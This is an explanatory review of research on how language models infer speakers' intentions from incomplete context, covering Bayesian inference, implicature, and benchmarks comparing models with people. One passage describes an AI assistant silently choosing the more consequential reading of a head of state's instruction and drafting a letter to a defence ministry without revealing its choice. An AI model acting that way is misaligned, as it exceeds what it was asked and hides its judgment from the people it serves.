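# Why language models may need more contextual detail than people to judge what others intend

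## What it takes to infer an intention from incomplete information

People routinely work out what somebody means or wants from a few words. A guest standing beside a closed window says, "It's a bit hot in here", and the host opens the window. The guest didn't ask for this, but the host inferred the request from things the sentence leaves out: people who feel hot usually want to cool down, an open window would help, and a polite guest hesitates to give orders in someone else's house. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) begins with nearly the same scene and treats it as typical of the ability that its experiments measure.

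Researchers disagree about whether language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, make this inference as easily as people do. Some experiments suggest that a model reaches the host's conclusion only when the text spells out more of the situation. In others, models do as well as people or settle on a conclusion too quickly. Part of the difficulty is that readers can need more context for different reasons. One may doubt that guests make requests this way, another may take the remark as only a comment about the temperature, and a third may suspect a request but not commit to that interpretation.

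### The basic terms

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. For example, after "so long and thanks for", a model gives "all" a high probability and "of" a low one. The model produces whole answers by picking a word, adding it to the text and predicting again. Developers then use a further stage, called post-training, to train it to follow instructions, avoid false statements and decline some requests.

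Engineers use "context" to mean the text a model has received so far. Psychologists and linguists use the word more broadly, for all the information available when someone interprets an action or a remark: the situation, the people, their history and the norms that apply. The host has most of this without effort, because the host can see the window and the guest's red face. A model answering a question about the scene usually has only the text. The text states some of the details the model needs, which are explicit, but the model must infer the implicit ones or supply them from general knowledge.

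Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, wishes and intentions to others and to use them to explain or predict what they do. David Premack and Guy Woodruff introduced the term in 1978, when they asked whether chimpanzees have a theory of mind. This ability need not involve language. Wellman (2024), in *Theory of Mind*, gives the example of a woman searching through her purse. An onlooker assumes she wants something, perhaps her phone, and that she thinks it is in the purse.

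Common ground is what the people in a conversation know or assume that they share. *Common Ground* (Clark, 2025) distinguishes communal common ground, which people have because they belong to the same profession, country or language community, from personal common ground, which comes from shared experiences. If the guest and the host had both sweated through a dinner in this room last August, "a bit hot" would remind them of that evening. Clark argues that chatbots can build little personal common ground because they have no biographies. A model trained on a vast amount of text can presumably acquire much of the communal kind, but someone would have to tell it about the August dinner.

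The guest's request is an implicature, a meaning that a speaker suggests without stating it. The philosopher H. P. Grice coined the term and, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, developed an influential theory of how such meanings arise. Abbaschian (2026) summarises the core of the theory in *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection*. Listeners expect a speaker to be informative, truthful, relevant and clear, and they use those expectations to work out what the speaker means. The guest's comment on the temperature would have little point if she wanted nothing, so the host looks for what she might want. The weakness of this method is that two people who start from different background assumptions can reach different conclusions.

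Speakers could avoid being misunderstood by spelling everything out, but that takes time, and most listeners do not need it. Speakers therefore leave out what the shared context already makes clear. *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora* (2026) assumes this in its model of communication. This habit is one reason to suspect that the text from which language models learn omits much of the detail they would need.

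### Bayes' rule for intentions

The host reasons backwards, from something the guest did to the wish that produced it. Bayes' rule describes how to do this with probabilities:

P(intention | behaviour, context) ∝ P(behaviour | intention, context) × P(intention | context)

The vertical bar means "given". The last term is the prior, which is how likely the host thinks an intention is before hearing the remark. The middle term is the likelihood, which is how probable the remark would be from a guest with that intention. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the host multiplies the two numbers for each intention under consideration, then scales the results to add up to one. The scaled results are the posterior, which is the probability of each intention after the remark.

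*Satisficing Mentalizing* (2019) gives the rule in almost exactly this form and credits the approach to Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum. The approach assumes that people act sensibly to get what they want. Without that assumption, there would be no basis for estimating the likelihood, because a guest who wanted air might just as well say something unrelated.

Linguists apply the same rule to speech in the Rational Speech Act framework. The listener estimates how likely a speaker would be to choose these words for each possible meaning, and combines this with a prior over what the speaker might mean. A strong prior can make up for a short message. Das, Demberg and Feit (2026), in *Must AI Spell It Out?*, tested this on 114 people who monitored four simulated drones with the help of a spoken assistant. Before each scene, a briefing covered either most or few of the problems to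 come. If the briefing gave a participant reason to expect trouble with drone 3's battery, the assistant could say just "battery low". Otherwise it would also name the drone. A full alert takes 1.5 to 3 times as long to speak. Participants understood the shortened alerts almost as reliably as full ones and spotted the problem sooner. All the listeners were people, so the experiment doesn't show how well a model would interpret the shortened alerts.

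Suppose a reader considers two explanations for the guest's remark, "It's a bit hot in here." She may want the window open, or she may only be commenting on the heat. To use illustrative numbers, the reader gives the request a prior probability of 0.4 and the mere comment 0.6. A guest who wanted the window open would make this remark with probability 0.6, and a guest making conversation would make it with probability 0.2.

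- Request: 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24
- Mere remark: 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12

The probability of a request is now 0.24 / 0.36, or about 0.67. The remark has made a request twice as likely as the alternative, although it was the less likely explanation before.

To turn a probability of 0.67 into an answer, the reader also needs a commitment threshold, meaning how probable an explanation must seem before the reader gives it as the answer. A reader with a threshold of 0.6 answers that the guest wants the window open, while a reader with a threshold of 0.9 replies that there is not enough information, even though both assign the same probability. Strachan and colleagues concluded that this kind of caution about committing to an answer lay behind GPT-4's low score on stories about social blunders.

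A sensible threshold for answering depends on how bad a wrong answer is compared with no answer. If it is ten times as bad, answering is worthwhile only when the chance of error is below one in ten, so the threshold is 0.9. If it is two and a half times as bad, the threshold drops to 0.6. Abbaschian includes the severity of errors in a formal model of misunderstanding, and gives an example where it matters much more than it does with windows. A head of state tells an AI assistant to prepare a letter to a defence ministry, but doesn't specify whether the action is preparatory or executive because that seems obvious to the speaker. The assistant picks the more consequential reading and drafts the letter, and nothing in the exchange reveals that it made a choice.

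Suppose the guest also fans herself and looks at the window, and that among guests who have already made the remark, those who want the window open are six times as likely to do this as those who don't. The comparison is limited to guests who have made the remark because fanning alone may only confirm that she is hot, which the reader already knew, and counting the same heat twice would inflate the result. The odds of a request rise from 2:1 to 12:1, a probability of 0.92, and both readers now give the same answer.

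### Three ways of needing more detail

The cautious reader needed the extra detail because their threshold was strict. A low prior has a similar effect. Somebody who thinks that guests hardly ever hint, and so gives a request a prior of 0.1, reaches only 0.25 after the remark and 0.67 once the guest fans herself and looks at the window. A reader can also misjudge the evidence. Someone who thinks the remark is equally likely whether or not the guest is making a request learns nothing from it, stays at 0.40, and reaches 0.80 with the detail.

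| Reader | Prior for a request | Remark is likelier under a request by | Threshold | After the remark | After the added detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reader | 0.4 | 3 times | 0.6 | 0.67, "a request" | 0.92, "a request" |
| Stricter threshold | 0.4 | 3 times | 0.9 | 0.67, "not enough information" | 0.92, "a request" |
| Weaker prior | 0.1 | 3 times | 0.6 | 0.25, "a mere remark" | 0.67, "a request" |
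| Weaker reading of evidence | 0.4 | no difference | 0.6 | 0.40, "a mere remark" | 0.80, "a request" |

An examiner who accepted only "a request" would mark the last three readers wrong before the detail and right after it, even though the strict reader first abstained and the other two gave a literal answer. The reader with the weak reading of the evidence only just gave that answer, since its probability of 0.60 for a mere remark is exactly the threshold. Two of the readers even need equally strong evidence. The strict reader must raise the odds of a request from 2:1 to 9:1 and the reader with the weak prior from 1:3 to 3:2, so both need a detail that is 4.5 times as likely under a request as under a mere remark. The examiner therefore cannot tell from right and wrong answers alone why a reader failed, however many details are added.

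Other questions can tell the three readers apart. If the examiner asks which explanation is more likely and doesn't allow abstaining, the threshold no longer matters, so the strict reader picks the request while the other two still do not. To separate a weak prior from a weak reading of the evidence, the examiner has to ask what the guest wants before the guest has spoken.

In *Non-literal Understanding of Number Words by Language Models*, Tsvilodub, Fränken and colleagues (2025) tested how language models interpret exaggerated prices. They reused a 2014 experiment on people in which a buyer states what an electric kettle, a watch or a laptop cost and participants judge the real price. When Bob claims that a kettle cost $10,000, listeners take him to mean that it was too expensive, because they know roughly what kettles cost. The researchers asked GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini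 1.5 Pro about priors, such as how likely anyone is to pay a given price for a kettle, and about what the buyer's statement meant. The models' estimates of the priors closely matched people's, with correlations between 0.89 and 0.93 for prices. Their interpretations of the buyer's statement correlated with people's at only 0.37 to 0.53, and they tended to take the number literally.

So these models had roughly the right prior but used it poorly. A prompt that walked through one example of the Bayesian reasoning raised the correlations to between 0.56 and 0.60. Prompts that mentioned only the speaker's goals, or only typical prices, helped about as much, which makes it doubtful that the models were carrying out the whole calculation. Newer models have replaced all three, but the method still applies to them. The probability a model states when asked may also differ from the one that governs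 its ordinary replies.

There is also evidence that inferring what someone wants and answering them are separate steps inside a model. In *They Infer What You Meant* (2026), researchers trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of six models. It could usually recover what the sender of a message wanted, even though the message never named it. Overall, the models represented what senders wanted more reliably than they acted on it. This gap appeared mainly when the sender had stated the wish, and was weaker and varied more between models when the models had to infer it.

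Bayes' rule leaves out at least one step, coming up with the possible explanations. A host who never considers that a comment on the temperature might be about the window cannot judge how likely that explanation is. Wagner, Alon and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Theory*, argue that tests of models mostly skip this step because a typical question already makes it clear that the answer depends on what a character believes.

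Nobody knows whether people or models multiply probabilities to infer an intention. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, point to rival accounts in which people imagine what they would do themselves, or link what they see directly to a mental state. They also warn against inferring the same process from matching answers, because a table of stored products gives the same results as multiplication without multiplying anything. The rule is still useful for describing a reader's answers, however the reader reaches them. The answers can behave as if the prior were low or the threshold high, and an experimenter can check which.

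### What would test the claim

Researchers can test the claim that models need more contextual detail than people by giving both the same stories in several versions with increasing detail. In the barest version, a guest says that it is a bit hot. The next mentions a closed window beside her, in another she fans herself and looks at it, and in the last she adds that she would love some air. If the claim is right, people will recognise the request to open the window in an earlier version than models do, and the gap between their scores will be largest when detail is scarce and close as more is added.

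Other results would count against the idea that models need more detail than people. A gap of the same size between models and people in every version would suggest that the models are worse at the task in general. If the gap widened as detail was added, the models would seem to have trouble using that detail. A model that found a request in the barest version would either need less detail than people or tend to find requests whether or not they were there. To detect that tendency, the experimenter needs some stories in which the guest wants nothing.

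Scores on the last version are a poor test, because nearly everyone will answer correctly and the scores will converge whether or not the claim is true. It is safer to compare how much detail people and models each need to reach the same score. Adding a detail to a text can also make it seem important. Someone in the room can see the window and ignore it, but a reader told about the window may wonder why the writer mentioned it. Hu and colleagues make this point about written stories generally: "when the scene is described in language everything becomes somewhat relevant". A fair test would therefore include versions padded with irrelevant sentences. It would also compare models with people given the same items, which Hu and colleagues recommend over assuming that people get everything right.

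Few studies have this full design, though several have pieces of it. *A fine-grained comparison of pragmatic language understanding in humans and language models* (2022) comes closest. It reports tests of people and models with and without the story that precedes a remark. Removing the story reduced both groups' performance most on irony, followed by deceit and by remarks that break the usual rules of conversation. This is evidence that people and the models of 2022 were similar in this respect, but two levels of detail are too few to show how much either group needs to begin succeeding. *DRInQ* (2026) varies the context around a fixed question. Das and colleagues varied the listener's prior knowledge and how explicit the message was, but included no models as listeners.

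The hinting task, a psychological test that uses remarks much like the guest's, once had a second stage in which the examiner asked more questions if someone gave an incomplete answer. Strachan and colleagues dropped that stage and marked each first answer right or wrong. GPT-4, tested in April 2023, scored higher than people. This is evidence against the claim, at least for hints of this kind, but a single score cannot show how much of each story the model needed to answer correctly.

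Most tests of theory of mind in models were not designed to show whether models need more detail than people to infer an intention. Wagner and colleagues write that these tests assume one correct answer and supply all the information relevant to it. They call for tests that include situations without full context, which is where any difference in how much detail people and models need would have to appear.

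## Supplying the tone, relationship and past events behind a remark

Esther asks Juan whether he can come to her party on Friday, and Juan replies, "I have to work." Esther knows that he isn't coming, though he hasn't mentioned the party. She expects him to cooperate by saying something relevant, an expectation Grice called the cooperative principle, so she takes his remark as an answer. She also has to infer, from what she knows about jobs, Fridays and Juan, that people can rarely be at work and at a party at the same time. If she knew that his shift ended at noon, she might conclude that he was making an excuse.

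Some implicatures need almost no such knowledge. If a host says that some of the guests have left, listeners can infer that others are still there, whoever the host is. Linguists call these implicatures generalised, and those that depend on the situation, like Juan's, particularised. The meaning of a particularised implicature often depends on the relationship between speaker and listener. *CEI* (2026), a test of how models interpret indirect remarks, draws on a theory of politeness in which people speak more indirectly the more awkward the request and the greater the difference in power between them and the listener. An intern who tells the director that the meeting room is "a bit hot" may therefore be making the same request as a colleague who says "open that window".

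In *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding*, Ruis, Khan and colleagues (2022) built an early test from 600 exchanges like Esther and Juan's, in which an indirect reply means yes or no. People averaged 86.2%. Without worked examples, models trained only to predict text scored between 51% and 61%, where guessing would give 50%. A later revision of the paper added GPT-4, which scored about 82%, and 86.5% when shown examples of step-by-step reasoning. Particularised replies, such as turning down a nightcap by mentioning an early start, were often harder than generalised ones for both people and models. GPT-4 still did much worse on them however many examples without step-by-step reasoning it saw. *The Pragmatic Mind of Machines* (2025) compared 22 models at three stages of training and found some sensitivity to implied meaning even before post-training, with further gains after it.

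Newer models do better on this test when they reason before answering, according to *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026), although GPT-5 read the word "some" more literally as its reasoning effort increased. Models still did worse than people in *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models* (Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues, 2026), which took some of its items from the collection that Ruis and colleagues had used. On 144 scripted two-line exchanges, people recognised 91% of the implied meanings and the best model, GPT-5.4 with its reasoning switched on, recognised 81%. The paper also used 50 exchanges from real telephone conversations. In one, a caller who lives close to a golf course implies that the family plays there. People recognised 78% of the implied meanings in these exchanges, the best model, Llama 3.3 70B, recognised 60%, and every other model did worse than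 guessing.

The human figures average several people's ratings of each item, which evens out individual mistakes and somewhat favours people. Real conversation is also messier than a two-line script, so missing context may not be the only reason the gap widens from 10 points to 18. A model failed an item when it rated the implied meaning as no more likely than its opposite, so each failure means the model missed the implication.

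### One question in several contexts

Hirona Jacqueline Arai and Xiang Ren found mostly the reverse error in *DRInQ* (May 2026), where models drew conclusions that were too strong. The test keeps the wording of a question fixed and varies who asks it, how and when, so the question alone can't give the answer away. "Have you done your homework?" can convey quite different things:

| Who asks | What the question conveys |
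|---|---|
| A stern father whose daughter is playing a video game | Stop playing and do it now |
| A panicking student, to her classmates | I haven't done mine |
| A teaching assistant who has just noticed a mistake in what they posted | I didn't want you to do that assignment |

Each item consists of a question, a context and five candidate meanings, which include the question's literal meaning and several that would fit in other contexts. In one item, a timid house guest asks a host sitting beside an open, draughty window, "Don't you feel cold?" The guest presumably wants the host to shut the window, but the candidates also include advice to put on a jacket and an offer to turn on the heater.

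GPT-4o expanded 30 hand-picked questions into 300, then wrote the contexts and meanings that went with them. Sixty-two people took the test, and Arai and Ren kept the 819 items on which at least four out of five respondents chose the same meaning. That shared choice counts as the correct answer, even where GPT-4o wrote the context to fit a different meaning.

The researchers gave 12 models the 400 hardest items. People averaged 0.88 on these, compared with 0.67 for OpenAI's o3, 0.65 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.62 for GPT-5. GPT-5 nano came last with 0.45, well above the 0.20 expected from guessing. Asking for a written justification made little difference to most models. The test had no option for declining to answer, so reluctance to commit to an answer can't explain the low scores.

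The paper's introduction gives a different figure, listing GPT-4o as the best model on a challenging subset, with 76%. In the detailed results, GPT-4o scores 0.62 on the hard items, behind o3 and both Claude models, and 82% on the full set. The 76% matches neither score, and the paper doesn't explain it. It may be left over from an earlier selection of items. The 0.62 is safer to use because it averages three runs and agrees with the paper's discussion of the results.

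The way Arai and Ren chose the hard items affects the size of the gap. They picked some because annotators and models agreed less on them, and others because annotators had disagreed with the meaning that GPT-4o originally wrote. People chose GPT-4o's meaning only 27% of the time on the hard items, against 94% on the rest. Selecting items on which GPT-4o had already differed from people builds in a gap. Items were also kept only if four out of five respondents agreed, so those respondents could not average less than 0.80 on them.

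The 21-point gap between people and o3 therefore probably overstates the difference on ordinary questions. GPT-4o's 82% on the full set is much closer to the human average, although the comparison favors GPT-4o because it wrote the questions. To score 82% overall with 62% on the hard items, it would have to answer nearly all the others correctly.

### Conclusions stronger than the evidence

Arai and Ren describe two patterns in the errors, with an example of each. In the first example, an older sibling confidently asks a younger one who is struggling with heavy groceries, "Do you need me to carry some of your shopping?" People took this as an offer of help, but the model interpreted it as a put-down, meaning that the younger sibling clearly couldn't manage alone. Arai and Ren suggest that the model inferred condescension from "confidently", while people relied on what they know about siblings.

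In the other example, a parent who ignored a child's earlier request for louder music now asks with a sheepish expression, "Could you please turn down the volume?" People took this as a request to turn the music down. The model chose the interpretation that the parent was apologizing for not having considered the child's love of music. It apparently treated "sheepish" as a sign of regret about the earlier episode, whereas people attributed it to the awkwardness of asking again. Someone in the room would have seen the parent's whole face, but the written example describes it only as "sheepish."

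In both cases the model had the same text as the people but drew a stronger conclusion from it. A parent who is apologising may well look sheepish, but so may one who is embarrassed to ask, so by Bayes' rule the word "sheepish" should shift the odds only a little. It seems to have shifted the model's answer a lot. Adding detail to the story doesn't reliably fix this, because the model can over-read each new adjective too.

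It is hard to tell how common over-reading is outside this test. Arai and Ren don't count the two patterns, and the test's format makes them more likely because a model can miss an implication by choosing only one plain reading, but can over-read by choosing any of several stronger meanings. Many of the hard items were also included because people rejected GPT-4o's interpretations, which Arai and Ren note sometimes needed assumptions that listeners don't usually make.

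Later evidence on hostile intent suggests the opposite. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (Wu and Shi, 2026) uses a story about a doctor who learns that a colleague is billing an insurer for treatment that never took place. The doctor either keeps quiet or reports it, and readers rate the doctor's motives on a six-point scale. In October 2026 the researchers tested Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1. When the doctor reported the fraud, all four models rated the doctor's intent to harm lower than people did, by 0.08 to 1.71 points, and concern for others higher, by 0.59 to 1.59 points.

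People and Gemma 4 12B, an open model from Google, read a similar story about an insurance employee and explained the employee's behaviour in their own words. Depending on what the employee did, between 8.5% and 16.3% of people's answers mentioned a wish to harm, embarrass or get back at the colleagues, compared with at most 1% of Gemma's. When Wu and Shi added a sentence that gave the employee a grudge, Gemma's share rose to between 55% and 93%. When they instead added a sentence of the same length about moving an armchair, it was 7% or less.

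This result comes close to showing that a model needs a detail people supply themselves. Some people imagined a grudge that the story never mentions, but Gemma 4 almost never did until the text included one. In Bayesian terms, it behaved like a reader with a low prior for malice. But the story has no correct answer, and most people didn't mention malice either. Wu and Shi also had no human answers to the version with the grudge, so the experiment can't show whether the model then inferred malice more often than people would.

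The model might have represented malice internally but left it out of its answers. To test this, Wu and Shi trained simple classifiers on Gemma 4's internal activity and compared the classifiers' readings with the ratings the model gave in the doctor's story. They found no sign of suppression. Ratings for self-interest and intent to harm did not differ reliably from the readings, and ratings for duty and concern for others were higher than the readings when the doctor reported the fraud. Such classifiers can miss some of what a model represents, so the result makes suppression less likely but doesn't rule it out.

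The two studies' findings about hostile intent can both be correct. The studies tested different models, and *DRInQ* included a hostile meaning in its list, whereas the insurance story left the reader to think of one. Models may also rely heavily on cues in the text, such as "confidently" or a stated grudge, and too little on motives that the text leaves out. Testing this would require running the same models on both tasks.

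Models can also respond to a cue in the right direction but too strongly. *Social Meaning in Large Language Models* (Mühlenbernd, 2026) reused an experiment in which Jamie says that a bicycle cost either "$500" or "about $500". In one version Jamie is making an insurance claim, and in another a friend is casually thinking of buying a bicycle. The 371 human participants each read one of six such scenarios and judged how competent, helpful or pedantic the speaker sounded. They judged speakers who gave approximate figures more harshly when the situation called for precision.

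GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced the direction of all ten effects in the human ratings, including the influence of the situation, but were less accurate about their size. Mühlenbernd divided each effect in a model's ratings by the same effect in people's ratings, so a ratio of 1 is a perfect match. On average, GPT-4o mini's ratios differed from 1 by 0.39, Claude's by 0.54 and Gemini's by 1.48. Gemini's errors were mostly overestimates.

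### Advice about evidence and explicit intentions

If models misjudge the evidence they have, advice on how to weigh that evidence should help even when it adds no facts about the scene. Mühlenbernd asked the models to list two or three plausible reasons for the speaker's wording before rating the speaker. The average error fell from 0.54 to 0.31 for Claude and from 1.48 to 0.85 for Gemini, but stayed about the same for GPT-4o mini. A worked example about the choice between exact and approximate answers made Claude and Gemini worse, raising Gemini's error to 2.09.

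*DRInQ* includes a similar experiment with four prompts. The first told the model not to infer anything from a detail unless it clearly mattered, the second to interpret the speaker charitably, and the third to work through the question, the context and the speaker's intention step by step, in that order. The fourth combined all three. On the full set, accuracy rose from 41% to 73% for GPT-5 nano and from 71% to 81% for GPT-5 mini, with the step-by-step prompt helping most. The accuracy of large models hardly changed.

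None of the prompts described the speaker or the situation, so missing context can't be why the small models initially failed the items they later got right. Some of nano's improvement may not concern social inference. It initially scored 41% on the full set, lower than the 45% it got on the hard items with worked examples, which suggests that it had trouble with the task's format. General advice can also have uneven effects. In *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs* (2025), a prompt explaining Grice's theory raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy on irony by at least 18 percentage points, but didn't improve its accuracy on deceit.

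In *Implicature in Interaction*, Hota and Jokinen (2025) told models what kind of thing the user wanted. They wrote 30 messages in which a user implicitly seeks information, seeks guidance or expresses a feeling. Someone who writes "My laptop is slow and keeps crashing", for instance, is seeking guidance. When asked to sort the messages, GPT-4o chose the most common human label for 26 of the 30, GPT-4 for 22 and GPT-3.5 for 10. On a typical message, about 72% of the 51 human annotators chose the most common label, so GPT-4o chose it more often than the average annotator did.

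Hota and Jokinen then had models reply to each message with and without a short description of the kind of intention behind it. The 84 people who rated the replies found them more relevant and better overall when the models had been given the description. Relevance rose modestly, by 0.21 to 0.36 points on a five-point scale, and the researchers found no reliable difference in how much each model benefited. In a follow-up using ten pairs of replies, people preferred the reply written with the description in 67.6% of comparisons. However, the researchers had chosen pairs whose earlier ratings differed by more than two points, so the percentage is weak evidence about typical replies.

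Telling a model the speaker's intention can therefore improve its reply, but that doesn't prove the model couldn't infer the intention itself. GPT-4o could usually identify the intention when asked, and the description may have prompted models to act on it. People didn't write replies with and without the same help in the study, so the results can't show that models need the help more than people do.

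### The details that writers leave out

Arai and Ren also asked sixteen people to write contexts, as GPT-4o had done for *DRInQ*. Each context had to make a given question carry a given intention, such as to insult. The people wrote 192 contexts, taking about two minutes on each. Both they and GPT-4o had instructions to make the intention obvious.

To make "Are we having dinner at home tonight?" an insult, one person wrote about a husband who asks his wife this the day after she tried and failed to cook a nice meal. The question was meant to imply that her cooking is poor, but the context leaves out the husband's tone, how the couple get on and what he said about the meal at the time. Without those details, he might be consoling her or showing that he appreciated the attempt. GPT-4o wrote about an adult child who sees a messy dining area and asks a parent the question "mockingly", so the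 reader knows how to take it.

People sometimes left out tone, relationship and earlier events even when told to be obvious, while GPT-4o tended to write these cues into the scene. Other people could generally understand the human contexts despite the omissions. On average, human raters found it easier to infer the intended meaning from them than from GPT-4o's contexts. GPT-4o's stated meanings sometimes went beyond what its contexts supported. The human writers also favoured conventional situations. Raters judged GPT-4o's context more novel in 37% of comparisons and the human one more novel in 22%, with no clear preference in most of the rest. A familiar situation probably needs less explanation because readers can fill in more of it themselves.

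None of this measures how much detail a model needs as a reader, since a model that spells things out when it writes may still understand a hint. A direct test would give models the 192 human contexts and check which gaps they could fill, but the paper reports no such test.

Models also tend to be explicit when this loses them points. In *Beneath the Surface*, Ahuja, Li and Lampinen (2026) had models play a game in which one player gives a clue to a picture and scores only if some, but not all, of the others identify it. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which won most often, gave clues that everybody understood 59% of the time, and GPT-5 75% of the time. The researchers then gave two players a shared set of stories, so that one could allude to something only the other would recognise. When models knew they shared the stories, the strongest gave 30% to 50% fewer obvious clues.

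The models rarely worked out for themselves that they had this common ground, even though they could remember the previous three rounds, in which a partner's clue might have alluded to one of the shared stories. In its written reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro showed awareness of the stories 96% of the time when told about them and 5% when not. For GPT-5, the figures were 91% and 10%.

Background information also helped with reading. Ahuja and colleagues generated stories that allude to historical events without naming them. GPT-5 identified the event 45% of the time when told to act as a deep reader. Adding an author's name that hinted at the event's culture raised this to 57%, while asking the model to read as a historian raised it to 93%, even without the name. Neither experiment included people, who might also need a hint to look for a historical event, or might fail to notice that another player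 had read the same stories.

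## Faces, voices and surroundings that a text leaves out

A host who hears "It's a bit hot in here" may also see the guest fan herself and glance at the window. The guest's tone can make the remark a complaint or a joke, and a pause before she speaks may mean she was unsure whether to mention the heat. Nearby objects matter too. If the window is already open and there is an electric fan beside the host, the guest probably wants the fan turned on.

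A written version of the scene contains only what the writer put in. "She said, glancing at the window" includes the glance but leaves out the pause, the voice and the fan. A model that reads a bare transcript can therefore misjudge what she meant because it never received the cue. A model that takes in pictures or sound can receive the cue and still not use it, either because it doesn't recognise the glance or because it draws no conclusion from it.

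Describing a visual cue in words, such as a glance, helps to show why a model misjudged what someone intended. If the model misjudges a transcript but answers correctly once a sentence mentions the glance, it could use the cue but the transcript had left it out. If it misjudges a video and the same sentence corrects its answer, it had trouble seeing the glance. If it still answers incorrectly with the sentence, it is failing to use the cue it was given.

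### One remark, different pictures

*VAGUE* (Nam, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) pairs indirect remarks with 1,677 pictures, about two thirds of them film scenes and the rest frames from first-person video. Someone outside the picture speaks to a person in it, and the model picks one of four options for what the speaker wants. One speaker jokes that the listener must be planning a party for the neighbourhood squirrels. The picture shows an open cereal box, which the speaker wants closed. With a second picture, which shows envelopes, the same joke would be a request to hand them out. Of the three wrong options, one takes the remark too literally, one fits some other scene and one names an object that isn't there.

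Each model answered from the remark alone, with a short caption it had written itself, and with the picture. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the film scenes, where guessing would score 25%.

| | Remark only | Remark and caption | Remark and picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 46.4 | 69.5 | 65.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 43.2 | 62.4 | 60.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 29.6 | 55.6 | 74.2 |
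| Idefics2 8B | 13.9 | 21.1 | 58.7 |

With the picture, people scored 94% on 400 questions drawn from the whole test, while Qwen2.5-VL 72B scored 72.3% and GPT-4o 62.3%. Nobody tested people on the remark alone or with a caption. They would presumably do badly on the remark alone, because the researchers chose questions that it doesn't settle. The models' low scores on the remark alone therefore don't show that they need more context than people.

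Giving GPT-4o a caption closed about half the gap between its score on the remark alone and people's score with the picture. It also scored higher with a caption it wrote itself than with the picture. That caption could contain only what GPT-4o had extracted from the picture, plus any mistakes, so the model had useful information that it didn't use when it answered from the picture. Over the whole test, it chose the option that fits a different scene 226 times with the picture and 165 times with the caption.

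Asking Gemini to reason step by step raised its accuracy with pictures from 60.6% to 64.4% but did not improve its accuracy with captions. The paper reports a smaller gain for GPT-4o with pictures, from 64.6% to 66.4%. However, the errors it lists for GPT-4o imply an accuracy of about 76%, unless about 160 questions went unanswered.

Qwen2.5-VL 72B had the opposite problem. It scored almost 19 points lower with its caption than with the picture, so the caption must have left out details that the model could use. This is a general weakness of captions, because a caption of two or three sentences may well not mention a cereal box that becomes important only when somebody makes a joke about squirrels.

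Even if the models had read the pictures correctly, they would still have scored below people. On the 400 shared questions, 60 of Qwen's 111 errors were overly literal readings of the remark, compared with 4 of the 24 errors people made. GPT-4o made 63 overly literal readings and 88 errors that suggest it had misread the picture.

### Three-second clips of two people

In *Modeling Dynamic Social Vision Highlights Gaps Between Deep Learning and Humans*, Garcia, McMahon and colleagues (2025) from Leyla Isik's group at Johns Hopkins University tested far more models, but less directly. They used 250 silent three-second clips of two people in an everyday activity. At least ten people rated each feature of a clip, such as how much the two faced each other, whether they were communicating and whether they were acting together. The researchers tested 348 image models, 8 video models and more than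 20 language models against these ratings. The language models couldn't watch the clips, so the researchers gave them captions written by 150 volunteers, at least five per clip.

The researchers recorded each model's internal activity instead of asking it questions. They used 200 of the clips to fit a formula that predicts the average human rating from that activity, then checked the formula on the other 50. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual ratings, where 1 is perfect.

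CLIP ViT-L/14, the image model with the best average, scored 0.78 for whether the two people faced each other, but only 0.49 for communicating and 0.32 for acting together. The language model with the best average scored 0.53, 0.64 and 0.58 on the same three features. The best model on every social and action rating was a language model, although most language models fell short of the level of agreement between people.

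The captions seem to have supplied what the image models missed, but the people who wrote them had already done much of the social interpretation, since the instructions asked them to describe the "actions and interactions" of the people shown. They often wrote that two people were talking. Shuffling the words in the captions made little difference to most predictions, so the predictions probably depended mostly on single words such as "talking". A caption like that gives a model the writer's conclusion without the gaze and posture that led to it.

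Qin and Isik (2025), in *Simple 3D Pose Features Support Human and Machine Social Scene Understanding*, isolated the cues. They used software to extract each person's three-dimensional position and facing direction from the same clips, giving twelve numbers per clip. Adding these numbers to the vision models' internal activity raised the average correlation by 0.29 for facing each other, 0.15 for communicating and 0.08 for acting together physically. The numbers came from video that the models had also processed, so most models had received the cue without encoding it in a form that a simple formula could use.

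This is good evidence about the vision models of the time but weaker evidence about today's assistants. Most of the models were image classifiers or systems that turn a sentence into numbers, and the most familiar language models among them were GPT-2 and relatives of GPT-3. The ratings also mostly describe what two people are doing, and judging whether one wants something from the other requires a further inference.

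### Helping or misleading

Shi, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested that further inference in *MuMA-ToM*. They generated 225 interactions in a simulated household and presented each one partly in video and partly in text, so that neither was enough alone. In one, Kevin asks Jessica whether she has seen a magazine, and she sends him to a cabinet in the bedroom. The video shows him opening the cabinet and closing it without taking anything. Assuming that Jessica knows what the cabinet contains, test-takers must judge whether she is trying to help Kevin, trying to hinder him or indifferent. The test's 900 three-option questions cover what a character believes, whether the character means to help or hinder, and what the character thinks the other person wants.

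Eighteen people answered a sample of 90 questions, three people to each, and averaged 93.5%. The best general-purpose model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored 56.4%, and GPT-4o scored 50.6%. Some of the models' mistakes came from misreading the video, where a hand can hide a small object. People can usually infer from context what the object is. If someone has just asked for juice and then takes something out of the fridge, it is probably juice.

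To see how much these visual mistakes mattered, the researchers gave GPT-4o the correct list of actions. Its score rose only from 50.6% to 53.2%, so on this test a written description of the missing cue barely helped. Even when GPT-4o was told that Kevin had left the cabinet empty-handed, it couldn't reliably say what Jessica was trying to do.

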